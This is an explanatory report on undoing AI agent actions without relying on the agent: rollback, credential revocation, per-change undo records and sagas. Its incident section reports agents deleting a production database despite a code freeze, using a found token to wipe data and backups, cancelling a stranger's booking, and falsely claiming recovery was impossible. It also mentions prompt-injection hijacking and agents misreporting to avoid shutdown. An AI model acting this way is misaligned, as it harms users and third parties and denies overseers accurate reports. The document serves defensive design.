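# Reversing AI agent actions without relying on the agent: per-change rollback and identity revocation

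## Agent actions, rollback and agent identity: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Businesses use agents to edit source code, answer customers, update databases and pay invoices. This work changes systems outside the agent. Each such change is an effect, and some effects are mistakes, such as deleting the wrong record or paying an invoice twice.

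Rollback and revocation are two remedies for the bad effects of an agent's actions. Rollback returns an outside system to an earlier state to repair what the agent has already done. Revocation withdraws the account, key or permission under which the agent works, which limits what it can do next. If an agent deletes a record, a company may need both remedies, because revoking access does not restore the record, and an agent that is still running with its access may delete the restored record again.

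Rollback and identity revocation are both fragile if they depend on the agent. A recovery plan that starts by asking the agent what it changed works only if the agent knows, can still answer, and answers truthfully. The alternative is for somebody else to be able to stop the agent and undo its changes, using records and permissions that the agent does not control.

### One tool call, from the model's choice to the commit point

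Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the agent chooses to remove the record of a second customer who has the same name as another.

The model cannot delete anything itself because, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, here the name of a deletion tool and a record number, and other software acts on that request. In this example, that software is the agent runtime, which runs the model in a loop, calls its tools and handles pausing, cancelling and timeouts. The tool's code may run somewhere else. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that run in the developer's application from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers.

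The tool sends the deletion to the database along with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves who is making the request. The database, or a gateway in front of it, checks the credential and whether its holder may delete customer records, then carries out the deletion. The commit point is the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw a change by itself. For a database deletion, this is typically when the surrounding transaction commits, and for an e-mail, it is when the recipient's server accepts the message. Cancelling is enough before the commit point, but afterwards somebody has to make a further change, such as restoring the record from a copy or refunding a payment that cannot be erased.

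The runtime then returns the result to the model as a message, with a flag if the call failed. In an example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is down and the model mentions the error in its reply to the user. This message is the model's only information about the outcome unless it makes another call to check. If the database deletes the customer's record but its reply is lost, the runtime reports a timeout and the model continues as though the record still existed.

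### What can be wrong with the agent

The term "faulty agent" covers several kinds of fault, including that lost reply. The kind of fault determines how far the agent's own report of what it did can be trusted afterwards.

The mildest is honest error. The agent mistook two customers for one, but if asked, it will say correctly which record it deleted and why. A false belief about its own actions is worse, because the agent will report something that did not happen or omit something that did. Lost or misleading tool results can cause this, as can hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible text where it lacks knowledge. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with the cyber security agencies of its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), describes a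 scenario in which partial failures lead to hallucinated outputs that downstream agents accept as true.

An outsider can also hijack an agent by prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a customer's e-mail. A hijacked agent keeps using its legitimate credential, so its actions look normal in the logs. It may also be able to delete the logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

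If the runtime crashes midway through a task, the agent leaves no account of what it did. For example, it may have deleted forty of ninety records, and nothing on the agent's side shows which forty. The last case is misreporting, in which the agent gives a false account although the true one is available to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown, and advise operators to check agents' reports against system logs through several independent monitoring systems.

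The agent's own account is a sound basis for repair only if the error was honest, and nobody can tell that from the account alone. A recovery plan therefore has to allow for any of the five cases.

### Three operations that share the name "rollback"

Engineers use "rollback" for reverting an agent's version or configuration, reverting its memory or conversation, and returning outside systems to an earlier state. From here on, "rollback" means only restoring outside systems. The difference matters because reverting an agent's configuration or memory does not restore a customer record that the agent deleted.

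Suppose the company first returns the agent to an earlier version. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes this practice in *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*. The team keeps a history of the agent's system prompt, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries, and switches back to an older set when a new one causes problems. Going back to last week's prompt may stop the agent from confusing customers who share a name, but it won't bring back the record the agent deleted this morning.

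So the company rewinds the conversation to a point before the deletion. The agent's history now contains no deletion, but the deleted data is still missing from the database. Rewinding also erases the agent's own trace of what it did, perhaps including the record number that somebody would need for the repair. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of checkpoint and recovery features in agent software, includes this mismatch in its formal model. If a checkpoint dates from time *c* and recovery happens at time *r*, the agent resumes with its saved state from *c*, while the outside world remains as it was at *r*. Saving more of the agent's state does not help, because even a checkpoint that covers every internal component leaves out the outside world.

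Wu and colleagues looked at twelve such systems and set out the reach of five.

| System | What goes back to the earlier state | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Project files, running programs, outside services |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | Project files, running programs, outside services |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest conversation turn | Files over 10 MB, earlier conversation, running programs, outside services |
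| Cline | Project files, task history, or both | Files outside the project, running programs, outside services |
| E2B | Files, memory and running processes of an isolated machine | Everything outside that machine |

Coding agents are a partial exception, because the project files they restore lie outside the model, but their coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the user rewind the conversation, the code or both. According to its documentation, rewinding restores only files that the agent changed with its file-editing tools. It does not undo changes made through shell commands, and it does not undo most edits by subagents. It also skips linked files, for which the documentation suggests asking Claude to reverse the edit or editing the file by hand. Asking Claude means relying on the agent that made the change. Anthropic points users to version control, such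 as Git, for permanent history.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a crash occurs between an agent's action and its record of that action. They used 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed resources. They interrupted each one between the external action and the saving of the checkpoint, then resumed it with the framework's own recovery feature. Recovery failed if it repeated an effect that had already happened or skipped one that had not. It failed in 90 of the 96 cases when the workflow acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved first. Because every interruption came at the worst possible moment, these figures do not measure how often the problem arises in practice. In the researchers' 1,735 benchmark runs, effects that lasted longer than the agent's record of them appeared in only 2.3%, which they attribute mainly to tasks that seldom touch outside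 services. The crash test does show that reordering the two steps will not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues instead propose coordinating with the outside service through transactions, requests that the service can recognise as repeats, or durable records of each effect.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. Their section on rollback is headed "the rarest capability". They describe their corpus as a scoped map, not a census, but the imbalance is consistent with the table above.

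### Identities, credentials and revocation

Computer systems distinguish between identities, credentials and permissions. An identity is the account or key by which other systems recognize someone or something. A credential proves that identity, and a permission is something the identity is allowed to do. For most people, a password covers all three, because logging in to a website both identifies them and gives them access to every function of their account.

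Programs usually identify themselves with a token rather than a password. A token is a string of characters, issued by an authorisation server, that gives access to certain resources for a limited time, called its lifetime. If it expires in the middle of a long job, the program can often use a second, longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. Some programs instead use a fixed API key, which works like a password that nobody ever changes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, describes a stricter alternative called SPIFFE. It automatically gives each running program a short-lived identity document, so there is no fixed secret to copy.

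Agents complicate this because they often act for a person, who passes some of their own authority to the agent. This is called delegation. South explains that a service must then verify the agent software's identity and confirm that the user meant to grant it these particular permissions. Many agents simply act as the user, so the service logs their calls as if the user had made them. This makes recovery harder because nobody can find the agent's changes in the log by name, and revoking the credential may also cut off the user. An "on-behalf-of" token avoids both problems by naming the user and the agent separately. An agent may also start subagents and delegate some of its authority to each, forming a chain.

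Revocation means withdrawing an identity, credential or permission before it would expire, as when someone changes a stolen password. Cancelling an agent's token stops that token, but an agent whose identity remains valid may obtain another. South therefore argues that the operator of a compromised agent should remove the identity itself, not just revoke its current credentials, and that the removal must reach every connected system. He suggests SCIM, the protocol companies use to open and close employees' accounts across many applications, though its extension to agents was still a draft in October 2025. Wu and colleagues describe how an active credential can be overlooked. An agent requests a new cloud credential, fails before recording it, recovers to its earlier state and requests another. It then manages the second credential, while the first stays active with nobody tracking it.

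An emergency stop should also work out of band, through a channel that the agent doesn't run on and can't alter. A stop button inside the agent runtime does not qualify, because a hung or hijacked runtime may never act on it. An administrator's console is out of band if the agent cannot read the administrator's credentials or edit the permissions stored there. If the agent has administrator rights over the identity system, no console in that system is out of band. South describes the same principle applied to granting permission. Under a protocol called CIBA, an agent sends a request before taking a sensitive action, and the user approves or refuses it on a separate device.

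New code has to be built, tested and released, and old copies of the agent keep running until they are replaced. By contrast, a permission stored outside the agent can be changed without changing the agent's code. In the design South recommends, a gateway intercepts each request and checks with a separate decision service whether to allow it. Once an administrator changes one entry in that service, the gateway refuses the next deletion. AWS lists tool permissions among the settings of the agent's own version, and a permission that only the agent runtime applies is only as reliable as the runtime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn of systems that check permissions only at start-up and keep acting on an "allow" that is no longer valid. It is harder to determine how far revocation affects work already under way.

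### What official guidance asks

In their guidance, the Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

They advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal, with its own cryptographic identity and keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any key not in it. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and delegations should carry expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants. An organisation that did all this could at least find one agent among many and cut off its access.

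The agencies say less about reversal. Their one explicit rollback item calls for mechanisms "to safely revert a system to known-good agent behaviours", which concerns the agent's version. They include reversibility after a task in a list of human control points, and they want organisations to classify actions by how reversible they are and require a human check before critical records are deleted. They also ask for logs of tool use, but do not specify what an operator needs in order to restore a deleted record.

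AWS is much more specific about the narrower task of restoring an earlier version of the agent. It says the team should designate one version as known-good, since the previous version may have shipped only an hour earlier and be unproven. Restoring the known-good version should take under five minutes, triggered by a person's approval or an automatic alarm, and the team should rehearse the procedure every quarter. A new version should start with 5–10% of traffic, to limit how many users a bad one can harm. These recommendations concern the agent's behaviour. AWS sets no comparable target for repairing what the agent did to other systems in the meantime, so a company could meet all of these targets without restoring its missing customer.

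Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced guidance for government bodies on 4 June 2026, saying that authorised staff would be able to pause or stop an agentic system when risks emerge. In the introduction to the guidance, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, the agency goes further than AWS by calling for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning that halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the "last known safe state", which could well include outside systems. The detailed criteria do not follow this through. The agency requires a unique identity for each agent, fail-safes, with automatic rollbacks as an example, and minimum technical requirements for kill switches, but it leaves each government body to define those requirements. It also asks for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, which helps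 before the commit point.

For shutdown and recovery, the introduction refers readers to a criterion on decommissioning. In that criterion, the Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to shut down the agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and ensure that tools and logs unique to the agent are "properly removed or repurposed". The criterion includes no step for reversing the agent's changes. The introduction says to keep logs secure, but a body that followed the criterion literally before anyone had repaired the database could discard the only list of what the agent deleted.

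## Incident reports: why recovery fails when it depends on the faulty agent

Repairing an agent's mistake involves six jobs: noticing the error, reporting what changed, keeping a record of the earlier state, holding the backups, writing the reversal and executing it. A recovery plan can leave any of these jobs to the agent, and each can then fail in its own way. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show failures in four of the six jobs.

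| Job left to the agent | How it fails | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | The agent treats its mistake as a success | Gym booking, April 2026 |
| Reporting what changed | The agent gives a false account of the damage or of the chances of repair | Replit, July 2025 |
| Keeping the record | The only list of changes sits where the agent can lose or delete it | None |
| Holding the backups | The agent's credential can delete the copies along with the data | PocketOS, April 2026 |
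| Writing the reversal | The agent works out the repair from the same mistaken belief | None |
| Executing the reversal | The agent lacks the permission that the repair needs | Gym booking, April 2026 |

The companies that ran the systems have confirmed the main events in the Replit and PocketOS cases. The evidence for the gym case comes mostly from the agent's user.

### A false report that recovery was impossible

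In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was experimenting with Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. SFist (2025) reported that he had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. The agent deleted his live production database anyway. By Lemkin's account, it then fabricated reports and user data.

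The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, saying that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis agrees with Lemkin and credits the service's checkpoints, which are saved earlier states of an application.

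The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start documentation, which, as The Stack pointed out, describes a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that includes database changes. According to the documentation, a rollback also discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. On that description, Lemkin could not have reversed the deletion without losing everything else that had happened since the checkpoint.

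The agent's statement about recovery overstated the damage, so a check for concealed damage would have missed the error. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have abandoned data that still existed. The engineer Jack Vanlightly observes that Lemkin recovered the data by going against the agent's advice. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent also produced an admission, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. The same model generated the admission and the false statement about rollback, so neither deserves more trust than the other. Lemkin found out that the rollback worked by trying it.

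Purvis says the agent hallucinated. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought it might have invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Under either explanation, the agent's answer was not a reliable basis for recovery.

In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. Purvis describes another fix that makes the agent search Replit's documentation so that it gives users more accurate information. That should make false answers rarer, but a user who asks the agent whether recovery is possible is still relying on the agent. Separate databases protect the live data even if the agent is mistaken, as long as it has no credentials for the production database.

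### Backups that the agent's token could delete

A report that recovery is impossible may also be nearly true, if the backups were deleted along with the data. This appeared to have happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

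Railway has confirmed how it happened, without naming the customer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token had the broadest of Railway's four access levels, which covers everything in the account. The agent sent the request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands, and the API handled it exactly as it would have handled a request from the customer's own scripts. If somebody had clicked "delete" in Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before deleting the volume, but the API deleted it immediately.

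Crane and Railway give different accounts of what happened to the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that they were on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion took both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy it used. Some copy must therefore have survived the agent's request, and PocketOS could not reach it without Railway's help.

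Tom's Hardware says Railway initially indicated to PocketOS that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. A copy outside the agent's reach is far more useful if the customer knows it exists and has practised restoring from it.

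The agent's candour did not help either. Crane's post is subtitled "It Confessed in Writing", but even a complete and truthful confession cannot restore a database. In this case, the quality of the backups mattered far more than the agent's report.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. API deletions therefore become permanent two days later, without relying on the agent's cooperation. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within those two days and the agent's token cannot shorten the delay. Abdelwahab does not discuss whether it can.

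### A cancelled place that the agent could not give back

The gym case became public on 10 August 2026, when the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays BBC coverage, dates the events to April. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, with Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. When he was fourth on the waiting list for one class, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top.

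The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the messages in which the agent told Bird what it had done. It wrote that it had tested whether the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, that the test "actually went through", and that he had already moved from fourth to third. The agent described the cancellation accurately but presented it as progress, and it was Bird who saw that something had gone wrong. If he had not read the message, nobody would have started a repair, and software that scans an agent's logs for errors would have found a successful request.

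Bird told the agent to put the person back, and the agent replied that it could not. The booking system checked whether a user was entitled to make a reservation or join a waiting list, but it had no such check for cancelling. When the agent tried to book or join a list for somebody else, the system returned "403 Forbidden", meaning that the request was not permitted. The agent had the information it needed to reverse its action, including the other member's identifier, but lacked the authority to do so. The member would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

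Giving the agent that authority would have been a poor remedy, since an agent that can book on behalf of strangers can do more harm than one that can only cancel. The gym or its software supplier could presumably have reinstated the member from the identifier and the old position on the list. Bird had the agent write to the supplier about the flaw, but The Next Web found no sign that anybody contacted the member. The class was later that week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, and after that nobody could restore the member's place. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a security company that sells a rollback product for agents, says in IT Brew that actions outside a company's own "four walls of control" are harder to undo.

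The evidence for this case is thinner than its coverage suggests. The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice stating that the agent was unable to reverse the removal, but the notice cites the ABC and mentions no investigation by ASD itself (ASD, 2026). The supplier told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Bird's own earlier account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, confirms that the agent could cancel other members' reservations but does not mention a failed undo. A1.ro reports that he has since deleted the post without explanation, and Information Age reports that members of the public were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. Accounts also differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked to move up the list.

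Another reason for caution is that the agent itself claimed the cancellation was irreversible, and Replit's agent had made a similar claim that was false. The gym agent's claim is more credible because it names the requests the agent tried and the error code it received, but none of these accounts mentions anyone else trying those requests.

### Keeping the record and writing the reversal

Neither a lost record nor a badly written reversal was the main problem in any of the three incidents. We can't infer much from this about how common such failures are, because people are more likely to publicise a lost database than an incomplete log.

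A Replit rollback deletes the conversation with the agent, including any list of changes recorded only there. In the Replit case, Lemkin had posted screenshots on X, which a rollback could not delete. Crash tests by Wu and colleagues exposed a related weakness, in which a saved record no longer matched the outside world.

Having the agent write the reversal is risky for a different reason. If the agent that deleted the record of a customer who shared a name with another is asked to recreate it, it may fill in the other customer's address and orders, because it still treats the two as one person. The repair would then look complete but contain the original mistake. Some research systems have a model write the reversal, but ordinary businesses have a simpler option. In the IT Brew article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks such as database updates to a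 fixed script, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. The undo file for the deleted customer would hold the deleted record itself, so the agent would not have to reconstruct it.

### What case reports can establish

Railway's description of a single confirmed incident shows that this kind of failure is possible and how it came about. The April 2026 deletion showed that a backup in the same account was not a separate safeguard, as a customer might have assumed.

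Case reports cannot show how often recovery fails. That would require knowing how many harmful changes agents made and how many they put right, and hardly anyone publishes a post about a mistake that an agent fixed within a minute. The AI Incident Database does not supply these totals, because it groups similar cases under the first one and requires a report from outside the database before an incident gets its own entry. Its entry on the gym, *Incident 1642*, lists two reports, one of them by Bird. Controlled tests do count attempts. The Next Web mentions tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, although that figure covers harmful actions, not failed repairs.

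The amount of coverage doesn't show how strong the evidence for an incident is either. Dozens of outlets carried the gym story within a day, but most of their information came from one report by the ABC.

### Common-cause failure

Even if the rate is unknown, the case for keeping the agent out of its own repair depends on whether the fault that causes a bad change also makes the repair more likely to fail. Engineers call this common-cause failure. For example, a hospital with mains electricity and an emergency generator seems to have two independent supplies, but one flood can take out both if the generator is in the basement.

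Suppose an agent takes 100 wrong actions, and the undo procedure fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to what went wrong with the agent. Then 5 actions remain unrepaired. If the fault behind the wrong actions also breaks the undo in 60% of cases, perhaps because the agent misremembers what it changed, then 60 remain. The number of unrepaired actions is the number of wrong actions multiplied by the chance that the undo fails *given that the action was wrong*, which may be far higher than the undo's ordinary failure rate.

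Ordinary testing can easily miss the difference. Suppose the 100 wrong actions are among 10,000 actions in total, and the undo fails for 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Adding the 60 failures among the wrong actions gives 555, or 5.55% of the total. A company that tested its undo on a random sample of all actions would measure a failure rate between 5% and 6%, and might expect about 6 mistakes to remain unrepaired when the true number was 60. To measure the failure rate for wrong actions, it would have to test the undo on those actions, with the agent in the state that produced them.

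All three recovery plans had a weak point at the agent, but only the PocketOS incident clearly shows one event damaging both a system and its safeguard. The request that removed the data also put the customer's backups out of reach. In the Replit incident, the agent ignored a freeze and then gave false information about rollback, but these may have been two separate faults. The gym agent's repair failed because of its permissions, which would have blocked a reliable agent as well.

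A second agent reduces the problem only if it does not share the first agent's fault. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, describes in IT Brew a cleaning company whose agent reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an old record or add a new one. A wrong choice can overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid. Combs added another agent that holds new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and signs of overwriting, so that an employee can undo a mistake. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread a form in the same way, and the employee would get no warning. The employee could still inspect the temporary store directly.

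### Agents that repair their own errors

Agents do routinely correct their own mistakes. A coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the code, often within seconds and without anyone noticing. Calling an administrator for every misspelt file name would waste time. The gym agent could also explain the flaw it had used and, at Bird's request, drafted a competent e-mail to the supplier.

This is a good reason to let agents fix ordinary slips, in which the agent has made a mistake but still gets accurate information about the result, has the permissions it needs and is trying to do what its user wants. A failed test is one example, since the error message arrives promptly and the agent is allowed to edit the code. These conditions do not hold for an agent that a hidden instruction has hijacked, one whose runtime has crashed, or one that wrongly believes the backups are gone. A long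 record of successful slip repairs does not show that an agent can recover from those faults, because the agent was working properly each time it made those repairs.

Letting a faulty agent attempt the recovery can also do further damage. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going" and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. He gives no figures, and Railway has an interest in attributing the problem partly to agents rather than wholly to its own API. Still, the agent could plausibly make another wrong change on top of the first, and securing a copy of the damaged system before the agent touches it again is an easy precaution.

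Suppose, in another invented example, that 90 of every 100 wrong actions are slips, which the agent always repairs, and the other 10 come from faults that also prevent it from making repairs. Making the agent better at correcting slips would still leave those 10 unrepaired. To reverse them, somebody needs a record, a backup and a permission that the agent could not have damaged.

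## Theory: what makes a single change reversible

A company can use a backup that the agent cannot reach to restore its data to an earlier time, but not to undo one change and keep the rest. Undoing a single change is possible only if the system saves certain information about each change as it happens and keeps it usable until somebody finds the mistake. Trying to undo a change without one piece of this information shows why that piece is needed. The example is again the agent that wrongly deletes a customer while removing duplicates.

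### What to save about each change

If the agent shares an account with employees, nobody can tell its changes from theirs in the log. Each change therefore needs its own number, tied to one agent's identity, so that an operator can list everything that agent did and pick out a single change.

The changed object needs a name that stays valid. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail store whose administrators could undo system-wide mistakes. Mail programs can refer to a message by its position in a folder, so message 12 becomes message 11 when somebody deletes an earlier one. An undo that restores "message 12" may then restore the wrong message. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier and stored it in the message's header.

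The undo also needs the deleted data. The agent's request contained only a tool name and a record number, which aren't enough to rebuild an address and a list of orders. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on conflicts between agents that work at the same time, gives the example of a command that deletes a whole database. In its design, every tool has a "prepare" part that runs immediately before the change and saves what the undo will need, in this case the structure of the tables and all their rows. An "exec" part makes the change, and a "reverse" part is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state. Last night's backup can't replace the prepare step because it lacks any correction an employee made this morning.

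Something other than the agent has to save the old value, since a confused agent may save the wrong customer's details and a crashed one may save nothing. The database, or a gateway in front of it, can copy the old value in the same transaction as the change, so that either both happen or neither does. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in a coding agent called OPENDEV. Its software logs every file that the agent creates, modifies or deletes through its own tools, and the user can undo with one command. If writing the log to disk fails, the agent carries on, and the only record left is in the program's memory. This is reasonable for a programmer who notices a bad edit within a minute, but a customer database is safer if the system refuses any change when it could not save the earlier state.

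Finally, the record needs an inverse or a compensating action. For the deleted customer, the inverse is to reinsert the saved customer data. A payment has no old value to restore, so its record should hold the details of a compensating refund. The people who build the tool can best write this step, because they know what the tool does and are not writing it during an emergency.

| Field | Example |
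|---|---|
| Change number | 4471 |
| Agent identity | duplicate-remover-2 |
| Object | Customer 20318 |
| Value before | Name, address and orders |
| Value after | None (deleted) |
| Version after the change | 8 |
| Undo | Insert the saved record under the same customer number |

### The undo rule

The version number protects changes made after the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent enters a wrong address for a customer at 11:04, and the customer phones at 14:00 to report that she has moved. An undo at 15:00 that simply restores the old value would overwrite her new address with her previous one.

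Let a record be *r* = (*o*, *b*, *a*, *n*), where *o* is the object, *b* its value before the change, *a* its value after, and *n* its version immediately after the change. The system adds 1 to the version at every write. The rule for undoing *r* is then:

- If version(*o*) = *n*, set *o* to *b*, which raises its version to *n* + 1.
- If version(*o*) ≠ *n*, leave *o* as it is and examine the later changes that depend on *r*.

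The system has to check the version and write the old value in one indivisible step, or an employee's edit could arrive between the two. Comparing values instead of versions would not be enough. Suppose the agent wrongly marks an account as closed, and an employee reopens it, then closes it again after the customer confirms by phone that she wants to leave. The value is the same as the agent left it, so comparing values would not show that the closure is now deliberate.

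An unchanged version means that nobody has written to the object since the agent's change, but somebody may have read it. If the agent set a wrong price and the billing system sent ten invoices at that price, the price is still at version *n*, and the rule restores it correctly while the ten invoices stay wrong. The system needs a record of which later changes used this one, and the operator should check it even when the version matches. The system can build this record by storing, with every write, the versions of the objects that the writer had read. This produces false alarms, because people read many things that do not affect what they do next. It also misses uses outside the computer, such as an employee quoting the price over the phone.

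The undo must also be safe to repeat. If the connection fails during the undo, the operator does not know whether it worked and will try again. Restoring an address twice is harmless, but taking 50 off a balance twice leaves the balance wrong. The undo should therefore have its own change number, which the database saves in the same transaction as the repair and uses to reject a second attempt.

When the repair happens at an outside company, such as a bank, a single transaction cannot cover both sides. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents an agent runtime that records each intended action before sending the request. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the runtime marks it as unknown. It may look up a receipt if the outside service allows it, but it never blindly resends the request. The same precaution would suit a refund, where a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

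### Adding 50 and overwriting a value

A change can sometimes be undone even after the record's version has changed. Suppose a customer has 200 loyalty points, the agent wrongly adds 50, and an employee later adds 30 for a purchase. The balance is now 280. Subtracting 50 gives 230, the balance the customer would have had without the agent's mistake.

This works because the two additions commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. If *A* is the agent's operation, *L* the later one and *x* the starting value, then undoing *A* last gives *A*⁻¹(*L*(*A*(*x*))). When *A* and *L* commute, this equals *A*⁻¹(*A*(*L*(*x*))), which is *L*(*x*), the result of the later operation alone.

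Now suppose the agent's tool overwrites the balance with 250 and the employee's program overwrites it with 280. Restoring 200 would lose the employee's work. Subtracting 50 gives 230, which is right only if the employee started from 250 and added 30. If she instead got 280 by counting the customer's receipts, the balance is already correct. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on recording the history of data as a series of operations, holds that undoing a write should have no effect if somebody has since written to the same place. That rule gives the right balance if she counted receipts, but not if she added 30. The stored numbers are identical in both cases, so only a record of the operation ("add 30" or "set to 280") can show which balance is right.

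Two operations may not commute even when both are simple arithmetic. If the company raises all balances by 10% after the agent's mistake, 250 becomes 275, and subtracting 50 leaves 225 instead of the 220 the customer would have had without the mistake. If she has already spent 260 of her 280 points, subtracting 50 leaves her at minus 30, which the company may not allow. Somebody then has to decide whether she owes the points or keeps them.

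In Brown and Patterson's e-mail system, every type of request comes with a test of whether it commutes with another request. Two incoming messages commute because the system ignores the order of delivery, but reading the messages in a folder does not commute with permanently removing that folder's deleted messages.

### One snapshot or three single undos

Suppose a company takes a snapshot of its database at 09:00. By mid-afternoon the agent has made 120 changes and employees have made 45. Somebody then discovers that 3 of the agent's changes were wrong.

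Restoring the snapshot removes all 165 changes. The company loses 162 good changes, 117 by the agent and 45 by employees, to get rid of 3 bad ones. Undoing changes individually reverts only the 3 bad ones and flags any later changes that relied on them. If 6 did, someone has to review those 6, and the other 156 good changes stay as they are.

A common compromise is to restore the snapshot to a separate copy and take only the three records from it. But if an employee corrected one of those records at 10:00 and the agent overwrote it at 11:00, this method loses the correction, because the snapshot was taken at 09:00.

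*EvoUndo* (2026) tests the same problem on changes that agents make to their own software and settings. Repairing outside systems is a different task, but the same logic applies. In each of 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed an earlier one, and the undo had to remove the first while keeping the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300, which the test design guarantees because a restore also erases the later change. The selective methods did worse when both changes fell inside the same structure, such as two additions to one list. Undoing a single change is therefore easiest when agents and people work on separate objects.

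Snapshots are still better in some situations. If 115 of the 120 changes were wrong, or nobody could tell which were, restoring the 09:00 snapshot and redoing the good work might be quicker. Brown and Patterson restore the entire system because a fault may have damaged data in ways that no record describes, then recover the lost work by running the users' requests again. In their tests, 10,000 simulated users sent 6.7 requests per second at peak load and replay handled about 8.8, so an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes to replay. Undoing three records doesn't take that long, but it relies on the records being complete.

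### Sagas and compensating transactions

The idea of pairing each step with an action that makes up for it comes from database research. Long transactions can hold on to parts of the database and keep shorter ones waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution". If a saga has steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ and the third fails, the system runs the compensating transaction *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

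A rollback has to undo the newest step first. Suppose one step changed a customer's status from "new" to "active" and the next changed it from "active" to "suspended". Undoing the newest step first sets the status to "active" and then to "new", its original value. Undoing the oldest first sets it to "new" and then to "active", so the first step's change is still in place.

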